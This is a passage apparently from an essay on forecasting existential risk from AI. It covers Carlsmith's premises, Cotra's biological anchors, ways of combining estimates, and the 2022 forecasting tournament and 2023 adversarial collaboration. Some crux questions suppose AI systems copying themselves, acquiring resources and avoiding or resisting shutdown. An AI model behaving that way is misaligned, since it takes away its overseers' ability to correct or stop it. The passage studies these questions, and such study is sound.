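The two columns of running totals are close at the fourth premise because the differences up to that point nearly cancel. The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people will build APS systems and that safe ones will be much harder to make, but less likely that a trillion-dollar disaster would follow. Most of the disagreement is about what would happen after such a disaster. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that it would grow into the loss of all human power and the superforecasters gave 5%, which accounts for a factor of 8 in a total gap of about 25. The sixth premise adds a factor of 2.4, but Carlsmith regards it as largely a question of ethics, on which he is less willing to defer to forecasters.

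The main crux (a question whose answer would change a person's forecast on a larger question) is therefore whether people could regain control after a very large accident. Comparing two overall probabilities would not have revealed this, which is a good reason to write an argument out in premises even if the product of their probabilities deserves little trust.

Multiplying the superforecasters' median estimates for the premises gives 0.2%, but their median for the whole argument was 1%. Part of the difference may be arithmetic. Suppose one person rates two premises at 90% and 20%, another at 20% and 90%, and a third at 20% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%. But the three people's individual products are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%. The gap may also reflect a bias in long chains of premises.

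### Cotra's biological anchors

A forecast of timelines needs a different structure, because the answer is a date. Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model, and when a developer could afford that much. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) explains the steps. Cotra measured computation in FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation). She took the human brain as proof that some amount of computation can produce general intelligence, then asked how much had gone into "training" the brain. That question has no single answer, so she used six, which she called biological anchors.

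| Anchor | Assumption about the training required | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network as powerful as the brain; feedback takes up to about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network as powerful as the brain, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
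| Neural network, medium horizon | As for short horizon, but feedback takes 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | As for short horizon, but feedback takes 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | As much computation as nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six estimates are far too low. Parameters are the numbers in a network that training adjusts, and a network with more parameters needs more examples to learn from. The horizon is roughly how much experience it takes to find out whether a change to the network improved it. If that takes a week rather than a second, each example is about 600,000 times longer, and training needs correspondingly more computation. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

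She then projected how much computation developers could afford. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years up to a limit of 1% of the largest country's GDP. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the weighted distribution that a developer could afford by that year. This came to about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052 that she rounded to 2050. Her conservative settings put the median at 2090 and her aggressive settings put it at 2040, according to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*.

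### Which inputs were wrong

Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible and puts the present range of opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Although it is too early to check the date, several of the inputs can be checked, and Alexander relied on John Crox, who in 2025 compared them with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025. Cotra had come close on spending and on the price of computation, but she had left out the growing length of training runs. Her large error was on algorithms. She expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it tripled each year. Combined, her inputs implied that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's figures gave 10.7-fold.

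A rough calculation shows how much that matters. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10^23 FLOP, and the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10^34, roughly 300 billion times more. Closing that gap takes about 21 years if compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and about 11 years if it grows 10.7-fold. Cotra's own median was later than 2041 because she expected growth to slow after 2025 and gave weight to larger anchors. Crox made the correction properly, using Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research. The measured inputs moved Davidson's median from 2043 to 2030.

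Cotra had warned that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main component. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 70% a year. She chose a slower rate because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark, but nobody could yet aim at a transformative model. Alexander reports that later research found that the apparent speed of progress varies tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard ones. Even 70% would have been too low, so her adjustment made the estimate less accurate.

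The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed the weakness early. He argued that an elaborate model could depend on one or two guesses. He mainly had the falling price of computation in mind, but he also mentioned algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra had entered important quantities as fixed values rather than ranges, which made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the median that Alexander now considers normal.

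Alexander thinks the model's structure was sound and a bad input spoiled it. In *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026), a LessWrong contributor blames the method instead. If a rough estimate has five steps, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the result will typically be wrong by a factor of less than five, because some errors cancel. This no longer holds if one step is a guess about something nobody understands. The contributor's example is the evolution anchor, in which Cotra assumed that the average ancestor's nervous system performed as much computation as a nematode's. How much computation worms performed has no obvious bearing on how hard it is to build AI. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors cancel out, so the estimates barely change if one keeps only the most plausible anchor. The contributor answers that an economist who allowed for both the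 Second Coming and an alien landing could say the same about a GDP forecast, but nobody would trust the middle of that forecast.

They also disagree about test-time computation, or letting a trained model compute for longer before it answers. The contributor says this explains much of the recent progress and is the kind of change Yudkowsky had warned would upset such calculations. A commenter on the post thinks it added about two years of progress without changing the long-term trend.

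Measurements so far favour Alexander on the growth rates. There is much less evidence about the anchors, because nobody will know how much computation transformative AI requires until someone builds it. A corrected median of 2030 is also appealing partly because it agrees with what many forecasters already believed in 2025. If transformative AI has not arrived by the late 2030s, the obvious explanation will be that the anchors were wrong.

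### Omitted routes, dependent premises and long chains

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives the probability of one route to an outcome, and there may be others. Carlsmith calls his 5% a lower bound for this reason. Someone might deploy a dangerous system even though it looks unattractive, or build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. A system without all three APS properties might also seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He excluded catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people.

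A forecaster can fix this by adding one entry that covers all the other routes. If the main route has a probability of 5%, and the chance of catastrophe by some other route when the main one fails is 2%, the total is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.9%. The 2% will be a guess, but leaving it out amounts to assuming zero. The superforecasters' answers suggest that the question's scope matters. They gave AGI a 40% chance by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, compared with their 1% for the six premises, though the 2.4% also covers 130 more years.

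Timelines models also leave out possible routes to transformative AI. Cotra asked when developers could afford to train one large model with methods like those of 2020. Yudkowsky argued that transformative AI would come sooner than her median, either because those methods would succeed quickly or because people would find better ones in the meantime. Alexander credits him with the right conclusion, although no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind has appeared. Adding routes can only make a forecast earlier, but a model may also omit obstacles. Cotra thought her model overestimated the chance of very early arrival because it ignored bottlenecks such as regulation.

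Another error is to treat premises as independent by using P(B) in place of P(B | A). Multiplication is correct if each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, as in P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). For example, six premises might each have a 50% chance when considered alone. If they are independent, the chance that all six hold is 1.6%. But if each later premise has a 90% chance once the earlier ones are true, the chance is 0.5 × 0.9^5, or about 30%.

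Carlsmith's premises are conditional, so in principle he avoids this error, but in practice it is hard to imagine having learned that the earlier premises are true. In a world where AI systems have caused a trillion dollars of damage, several safeguards that people now count on have already failed, and a forecaster should trust the remaining ones less. But a disaster on that scale might also frighten governments into acting, which would make the next premise less likely. Forecasters can answer the objection by asking at every step what they would have learned if the earlier premises were true, which may lower the probability of the next premise as well as raise it.

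Yudkowsky named the remaining problem the "multiple-stage fallacy". People are reluctant to call any single stage nearly certain, so they can make almost any conclusion look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. If ten stages should each get a probability of 98%, their joint probability is 82%, but someone who never gives a stage more than 80% will put it at 11% at most.

Carlsmith tested his own estimate by restating the argument with three premises. He gave 65% to APS systems being feasible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to the unsafe ones causing an existential catastrophe, for a product of 4.6%. He also restated the argument in terms of humanity avoiding catastrophe, with an implied probability of about 95%. He didn't claim that these checks showed much, because he was used to the six premises by then and had tried to keep all the versions consistent. A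 better test would use people who had not seen the longer version. The superforecasters' estimates are closer to such a test. Their overall estimate of 1% exceeds the 0.2% obtained by multiplying their estimates for the premises, as we would expect from the fallacy, although the arithmetic of medians would also produce a gap in that direction.

In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith argued that abandoning decomposition is no solution, because people can overlook how many things a claim requires when it isn't broken into stages. The planning fallacy supports his argument, since a plan that looks sound as a whole can depend on many things going right. A forecaster may estimate too low a probability by multiplying stages, or too high a probability by judging the story as a whole. The forecaster can make both estimates and treat a large gap between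 them as a sign that at least one stage needs more thought.

### Ways of combining two estimates

Now suppose that a base rate gives 1% for some outcome and a detailed argument gives 20%. Three common methods give different answers.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (1% + 20%) / 2 | 10.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | odds of √(1/99 × 20/80) = 0.050 | 4.8% |
| Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio of 10 | odds of 1/99 × 10 = 0.101 | 9.2% |

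The plain average is right for a forecaster who believes that one of the two methods is correct but has no idea which, and so gives 1% and 20% each a 50% chance of being the true figure. A forecaster who gives the argument only a 10% chance of being correct would get 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. Cotra averaged her anchors on the same principle, treating them as rival hypotheses about how much computation is needed. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* points out that this works only if the list of hypotheses is sensible. Averaging can also reduce random error when several methods measure the same thing, but then the methods should roughly agree, and Cotra's medians span 13 orders of magnitude.

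A plain average barely changes when the lower estimate becomes much smaller. If the base rate were one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the average would fall only from 10.5% to 10.0%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall from 4.8% to 0.5%. To calculate the geometric mean, the forecaster converts both probabilities to odds, multiplies them and takes the square root. This method treats a step from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 as about as large as a step from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. It suits two estimates of similar quality that draw on much the same information and differ because each contains some error.

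The geometric mean also gives the same result whether we update on new evidence before or after combining the two estimates. If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4, both orders give 16.7%. With the plain average, updating first gives 26.9% and averaging first gives 31.9%. However, one overconfident estimate can dominate the geometric mean. An estimate of zero makes the result zero, however good the other estimate is.

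Bayes' rule combines the two figures by treating the argument as evidence that updates the base rate. This requires a likelihood ratio, but the argument supplies only a probability. To find the ratio, a forecaster has to ask how much more often such a convincing argument would exist if its conclusion were true than if it were false. Suppose 10 of 1,000 alarming claims are true. If people can produce an argument this good for 8 of the 10 true claims and 79 of the 990 false ones, the likelihood ratio is about 10, and a claim with such an argument has a 9.2% chance of being true. Accepting the argument's 20% outright would imply a likelihood ratio of about 25. Nobody has counted arguments about AI in this way, so the ratio of 10 is a judgment, though one about a clearly defined quantity.

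This method works best when the base rate and the argument use separate information, because otherwise it counts the shared information twice. Carlsmith had already lowered his probabilities to allow for the poor record of such visions, so reducing his 5% again for the same reason would count that record twice.

Another person's forecast can also be evidence. Carlsmith reasoned that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have raised his estimate, then lower numbers had to reduce it. The size of the reduction depends on what he had expected. Suppose, with invented figures, that his estimate was 5%, that he saw a 75% chance their numbers would be lower, and that he would have moved to 8% if they were not. Lower numbers should then take him to 4%, since 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 8% = 5%. Carlsmith lowered his actual estimate only somewhat. He had probably expected lower numbers, the superforecasters'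 written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to trust their record on questions so far ahead. But he conceded that good forecasters may succeed because of how they weigh considerations, which a written review might not show.

The choice of averaging method matters much less when the estimates are close. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 8%, while Cotra's for transformative AI was 18%. The plain average is 13%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 12%. The two events differ slightly, and the estimates are less independent than they look because one of Davidson's calculations borrowed an estimate of the brain's computation. When two estimates differ twentyfold, a forecaster will usually learn more by finding out why than by choosing a formula.

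### What the forecasting tournaments support

Philip Tetlock's research is the main evidence that people cite for combining base rates with case-specific details. His Good Judgment Project recruited volunteers to forecast world events, and Kokotajlo summarised the results in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019). The project pooled its volunteers' forecasts, then "extremized" the pooled probability by pushing it further toward 0% or 100%. The usual reason is that each person holds only part of the evidence, so a group that leans one way should lean further if its members have all of it. That reasoning doesn't apply when one forecaster combines a base rate with an argument. Extremizing the 4.8% above would push it down toward the base rate, even though there was no new evidence against the argument.

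The project also ran a randomized trial of a one-hour training module. According to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*, the module taught calibration (matching stated confidence to how often one is right), base rates, Bayesian updating and ways to avoid biases. The same piece describes superforecasters as people who adjust a probability for the unusual features of a case and keep revising it as news arrives. Of the three methods, their approach most resembles Bayes' rule with a base rate as the prior. Their results support using it for AI only indirectly, because they learned how their questions turned out and could correct their habits.

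As Kokotajlo argued in *Taboo "Outside View"*, none of this supports using intuitive weights to combine the outside and inside views. The original research used reference classes to correct intuition, whereas the weighted mix leaves the final answer to intuition. If the base rate is 1% and the argument gives 20%, raising the argument's weight from 10% to 90% raises the result from 2.9% to 18.1%.

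Kokotajlo accepts averaging itself. His list of acceptable phrases includes one for a person who finds a model compelling but gives it only 50% weight to leave room for other methods. That person has chosen the weight by judgment and can say so without claiming that Tetlock's work supports it.

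## Comparing forecasters who rely on base rates with those who rely on arguments

Nobody can say how much weight a base rate deserves against an argument, so it would help to know whether people who rely on base rates forecast better than people who rely on arguments. The closest available comparison, between superforecasters and domain experts, is rough because both groups use both methods. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, records how each side defended its view in a long debate. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters, argued from mechanisms, saying that many separate things would have to go wrong before AI wiped out humanity and that killing everybody is hard. The worried domain experts used a reference class, pointing to what happened to large mammals once humans arrived. A difference in accuracy between the groups could therefore come from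 knowledge of the subject or the kind of person who joins each group, as well as from method.

### The tournament of 2022

Ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this comparison. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy comes slowly for existential risks and that good short-run proxies for the outcome are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger and Tetlock both work, tried a different design in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts worked through 172 questions on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and related subjects, and argued about them in teams. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for written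 reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

Many of the questions would not resolve for decades, so the organisers also needed something they could reward immediately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that they offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive reasons and correctly predicted other participants' forecasts. The institute is testing whether skill at predicting others' forecasts is an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting. The participants who were best at this gave lower estimates of every risk. This supports the lower estimates only if the skill does go with long-range accuracy, which nobody will know for a long time.

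The table gives each group's medians for events before 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The AI figures come from Rosenberg and colleagues and the nuclear ones from a commenter on the announcement.

| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
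| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

The gap between the groups in percentage points was largest for AI and smallest for nuclear war, but their forecasts of extinction differed by almost the same factor in both cases. Some of the gap on AI probably comes from differences that have little to do with AI. People who fear a risk may be more likely to make a career of studying it, which would raise the experts' figures in every field. Forecasts were also highly correlated across topics, so people who gave high figures for AI tended to give high figures for disease and nuclear war too.

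Estimates of probabilities this small also depend on the format in which people give them. In a survey of the public for the same project, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's employees, replying to a commenter, thought the effect on tournament participants was smaller because the experts already had views and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. The commenter answered that even a much smaller effect could change the estimates a lot.

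Few participants changed their minds, including the most active ones, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

### The first questions to resolve

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

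| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave the actual outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but they were surprised too. They had forecast a first Olympiad gold in 2030, while the superforecasters had forecast 2035. The four results are weaker evidence than four independent surprises would be, because they all reflect the same rapid improvement in AI, and anyone who had foreseen it would have done well on all of them.

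The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

In both fields, the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about hydrogen. Perhaps the AI specialists understood their subject better. Or perhaps specialists in any technology have high expectations for it, and those in AI happened to work in a field that sped up. A handful of outcomes in two fields aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

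Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Yet individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two mechanical rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but was not enough to beat the trend rule.

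The rules succeeded partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who assumed no change in AI test scores would presumably have done even worse than the superforecasters, who expected some progress but too little. Some older evidence also favours expertise. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a study by Tetlock and others in which experts beat simple extrapolation from base rates over 25 years, at least on some types of question, although the experts were much less accurate over 25 years than over two.

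The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to believe. They sorted participants into quarters by accuracy and compared the quarters' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Superforecasters therefore can't cite their record in this tournament as support for their 0.38%, and the experts' advantage on four AI outcomes doesn't establish their 3%. But the test is weak, because participants' scores also depended on luck and on questions about other subjects, such as carbon capture and nuclear weapons. A commenter on the 2023 announcement noted that some forecasters with outstanding records elsewhere, including the group Samotsvety, put the risk from AI above the superforecasters' figure, but acknowledged that so few cases are weak evidence.

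More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The institute has meanwhile set up a standing panel of experts to follow forecasts of AI progress.

### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

Some readers of the tournament's results thought that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for AI risk. Scott Alexander doubted that even a smart person could understand it after a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions. The institute tested this with an eight-week adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, in which opponents worked together to find out what evidence would change their minds.

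Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject and were concerned about it. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31. The sceptics read a recommended series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, and questioned specialists from organisations including DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side in which both had to summarise the opposing view and look for cruxes. Moderators sat in on about 35 of these calls.

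The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Group | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end | Range, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
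| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Persuasion explains little of even this slight convergence. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, so the median rose while the mean fell. A sixth sceptic raised a forecast only to correct a typing error. Six of the concerned forecasters lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of those six cited the reaction of governments and the public, since GPT-4 had just come out and politicians were beginning to talk about regulation. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, which is a rare recorded case of a base rate changing someone's forecast in this debate.

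### How the researchers scored cruxes

Participants and researchers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes that would resolve by 2030, and the researchers collected forecasts on the most promising. For each crux, participants gave the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe if it occurred. The researchers calculated the probability of catastrophe if the event did not occur. Suppose someone starts with a 25% probability of catastrophe, gives the event a 20% chance and would drop to 6.2% if it happened. The probabilities of catastrophe with and without the event, weighted by the chance of each case, must average 25%, so the probability without the event is (25% − 0.2 × 6.2%) / 0.8 = 29.7%.

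The researchers' first measure, the value of information, is how much a person can expect to learn from the answer. An event that would transform someone's forecast scores low if that person thinks it will almost certainly not happen. Write C for the crux, U for the catastrophe, and

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

for the uncertainty in a probability p, which is zero at 0% and 100% and greatest at 50%. The published examples match the formula

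value = H(P(U)) − P(C) × H(P(U | C)) − P(not C) × H(P(U | not C))

or present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that will remain. An oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of it, so the researchers also express each value as a share of H(P(U)). The person in the example would get about 5% of what the oracle could provide. Rosenberg and colleagues found that at least half of each group had a question roughly that good or better. However, they picked each person's best question from more than 30, and most of the answers were ten-minute guesses, so some of those high scores are probably noise.

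The other measure, the value of discrimination, is how far two people expect to move toward each other once they learn the answer to a question. One of the best questions on this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the typical pair of opponents started 22.7 percentage points apart and could expect to be 21.5 points apart after learning the answer, which would close about 5% of the gap.

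In principle, a crux can close much more of the gap between forecasters. Suppose Alice puts extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both say 90% if AI sets off explosive economic growth by 2030 and under 1% if it does not. They differ only about whether the growth will come, which Alice gives a 1% chance and Bob 44%. Once they find out, they'll agree almost completely. The real participants did disagree about the METR question, with the median sceptic giving a positive finding a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. But they also disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. It would raise the median sceptic's risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% and leave the median concerned participant's estimate at 25%.

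Arithmetic explains some of the remaining gap. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of seeing evidence that would raise it to 1%, because a higher chance would already imply a higher estimate. For evidence that would raise it to 20%, the limit is 0.5%. A sceptic at 0.1% therefore can't consistently expect to be persuaded by 2030. Seventy years would also remain after 2030 in which things could go wrong. The two sides may also picture different events when they read the same question. If it describes an AI that resisted being switched off, a sceptic might imagine a case that only technically met the criteria, while a concerned participant might imagine a system defying a government.

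Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median member of each group would learn nothing about catastrophe from finding out whether the American economy grew by at least 4% a year until 2030, or whether the government began requiring tests of AI systems before release. The concerned group would learn most from finding out whether the economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. That answer would be 8.9% as informative to them as the oracle's, but the sceptics would learn almost nothing from it.

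### Peers who change their minds

For both groups, the most informative question with a 2030 date was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The superforecasters' question was whether, by 2030, the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more, up from about 0.4% in 2022. The other group's question was whether at least three of five well-known AI alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would say their estimate of the risk had halved.

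| Event by 2030 | Group answering | Chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it does not | Share of oracle's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters reach 5% | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters reach 5% | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 0.43% |
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | Sceptics | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0% |
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 2.43% |

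Each entry is a separate median, so the figures in a row do not combine exactly. The sceptics would ignore a change of mind among alignment researchers, while the concerned would pay some attention to one among superforecasters. The two groups would also respond to their own peers by different amounts. If the typical superforecaster reached 5%, the median sceptic would go only to 1%, still well below those peers. If the alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would cut theirs by much more than half, from 25% to 6%. Perhaps the concerned assume that only a real advance in making AI safe could change the minds of three of those five researchers.

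People might follow their peers to fit in, or because a change of mind by someone they trust suggests that important evidence has emerged. The institute thinks the second explanation is more likely but has not separated the two. If it is right, the finding is less damning than it sounds, because forecasters cannot list today all the evidence that might emerge by 2030, and "whatever would convince my colleagues" covers all of it. That answer is still a poor guide for research because it doesn't specify what to look for. Even the best of these questions provides only one or two per cent of what the oracle could.

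### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups came much closer when the researchers extended the period and asked about other outcomes as well as extinction. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery within the next 1,000 years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with sceptics putting the chance at 90% and concerned participants at 88%. But the concerned participants expected AI to displace humanity as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

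The researchers changed the period and the outcomes together, so one cannot tell how much of the agreement comes from each, and the disagreement may be less about speed than these forecasts suggest. If the sceptics' 30% accrued at a steady rate, about 2.7% would fall before 2100. Their forecast of an existential catastrophe by then was 0.12%, and they gave 1% to AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. So they must expect either that the danger will grow later or that much of the 30% consists of milder outcomes. The concerned gave 32% to AI killing more than 60% of humanity, still some 30 times the sceptics' figure, so only a small part of the dispute is about whether a few people would survive.

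### Why the groups did not converge

Several participants in the 2022 tournament blamed its format for the continued disagreement. One recalled working with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details in the meantime. Another suspected that team loyalties had made people stubborn. But format can't be the main reason, because the two sides still disagreed after the 2023 collaboration, which had moderators, regular calls and fewer people. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement well either, since in a closing survey each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Some participants still felt misunderstood, though, and a person can summarise an argument without grasping why others find it convincing.

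*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), offers a less flattering account. The researchers argue that participants' failure to change their forecasts much after four months of discussion is easier to explain if people look for confirmation of what they already think, and do so more freely when no result can embarrass them for decades, than if they weigh evidence by Bayes' rule. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

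The first of those findings is weak evidence of bias, because someone who sincerely expects the danger to come from much more capable systems will also make ordinary forecasts for next year. The second is better evidence, because it shows a mistaken belief about other people that discussion should have corrected. Neither finding explains why the sceptics did not change their forecasts. Bayes' rule also allows more lasting disagreement than the article's summary implies, because people who start with very different probabilities can agree on an argument's strength and still disagree widely afterwards.

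It is hard to justify by Bayes' rule how little each side learned from the other's opinion. A sceptic at 0.12% who thought there was a 5% chance that the concerned were right to say 20% should have answered about 1.1%. Very few sceptics can have given the concerned even a 5% chance of being right. The concerned lowered their median by more percentage points than the sceptics moved theirs, but in log odds the two medians moved by similar amounts, about 3% of the original distance between them for the sceptics and 5% for the concerned.

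Each group had reasons to discount the other's view that weren't specific to AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned gave such arguments more weight. Drawing on an interview with Karger, 80,000 Hours adds in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* that sceptics think the world is more resilient, and that the groups disagree about how well people can coordinate to regulate AI. The groups were also repeating the old dispute over reference classes, in which the sceptics use slow change and the concerned use the arrival of a more capable species. Eight weeks of conversation produced no new cases for either class.

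Selection probably explains much of the rest. For the collaboration, the institute picked sceptics whose tournament forecast of extinction from AI was below 1%, and who had already spent four months in discussion with experts without being persuaded. It picked concerned participants whose forecasts it expected to be above 10%, starting from recommendations by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and it wanted people who could present the worried view clearly. Anyone who had wavered was unlikely to qualify for either side. The collaboration was therefore a fair test of whether committed opponents can persuade each other, but it provides little evidence about how a newcomer would respond to the same arguments.

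The tournament had a milder version of the same problem. Its organisers advertised for participants on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worry about existential risk, and about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A commenter suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, which might also make them more willing to believe in catastrophe. This kind of selection could explain part of the gap between the medians. It doesn't explain why people on both sides kept their views, because the organisers didn't choose participants for disagreeing.

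Experience in other fields suggests that this lack of convergence is not unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of those scholars had run studies together and learned under what conditions each side's theory held. The AI forecasters had no experiment to run, and most of the questions they agreed on will not resolve until 2030.

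## Measuring how expert opinion on AI has moved

Eight weeks of debate barely changed the opponents' views in the 2023 collaboration, but the views of AI researchers as a profession appear to have changed a lot. Surveys have asked researchers when machines will have an even chance of outperforming people at every task, and between 2016 and 2024 the estimate moved 19 years earlier. Some of that shift may come from changes in who answered and what they were asked, so a forecaster has to rule those out before treating the shift as a change of mind.

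### What has to stay the same

Comparing two surveys requires first checking whether the same people answered, whether the wording matched, whether terms such as AGI were defined the same way, and whether the questions concerned the same event.

When a group's membership changes, its median forecast can move in the opposite direction to its members' own forecasts. Suppose seven researchers, A to G, say when they expect AGI. In a second survey two years later, F and G do not reply, while H and I answer for the first time.

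| Researcher (invented) | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2035 | 2040 |
| B | 2040 | 2045 |
| C | 2045 | 2050 |
| D | 2060 | 2065 |
| E | 2070 | 2075 |
| F | 2080 | no reply |
| G | 2090 | no reply |
| H | not invited | 2030 |
| I | not invited | 2035 |
| Median | 2060 | 2045 |

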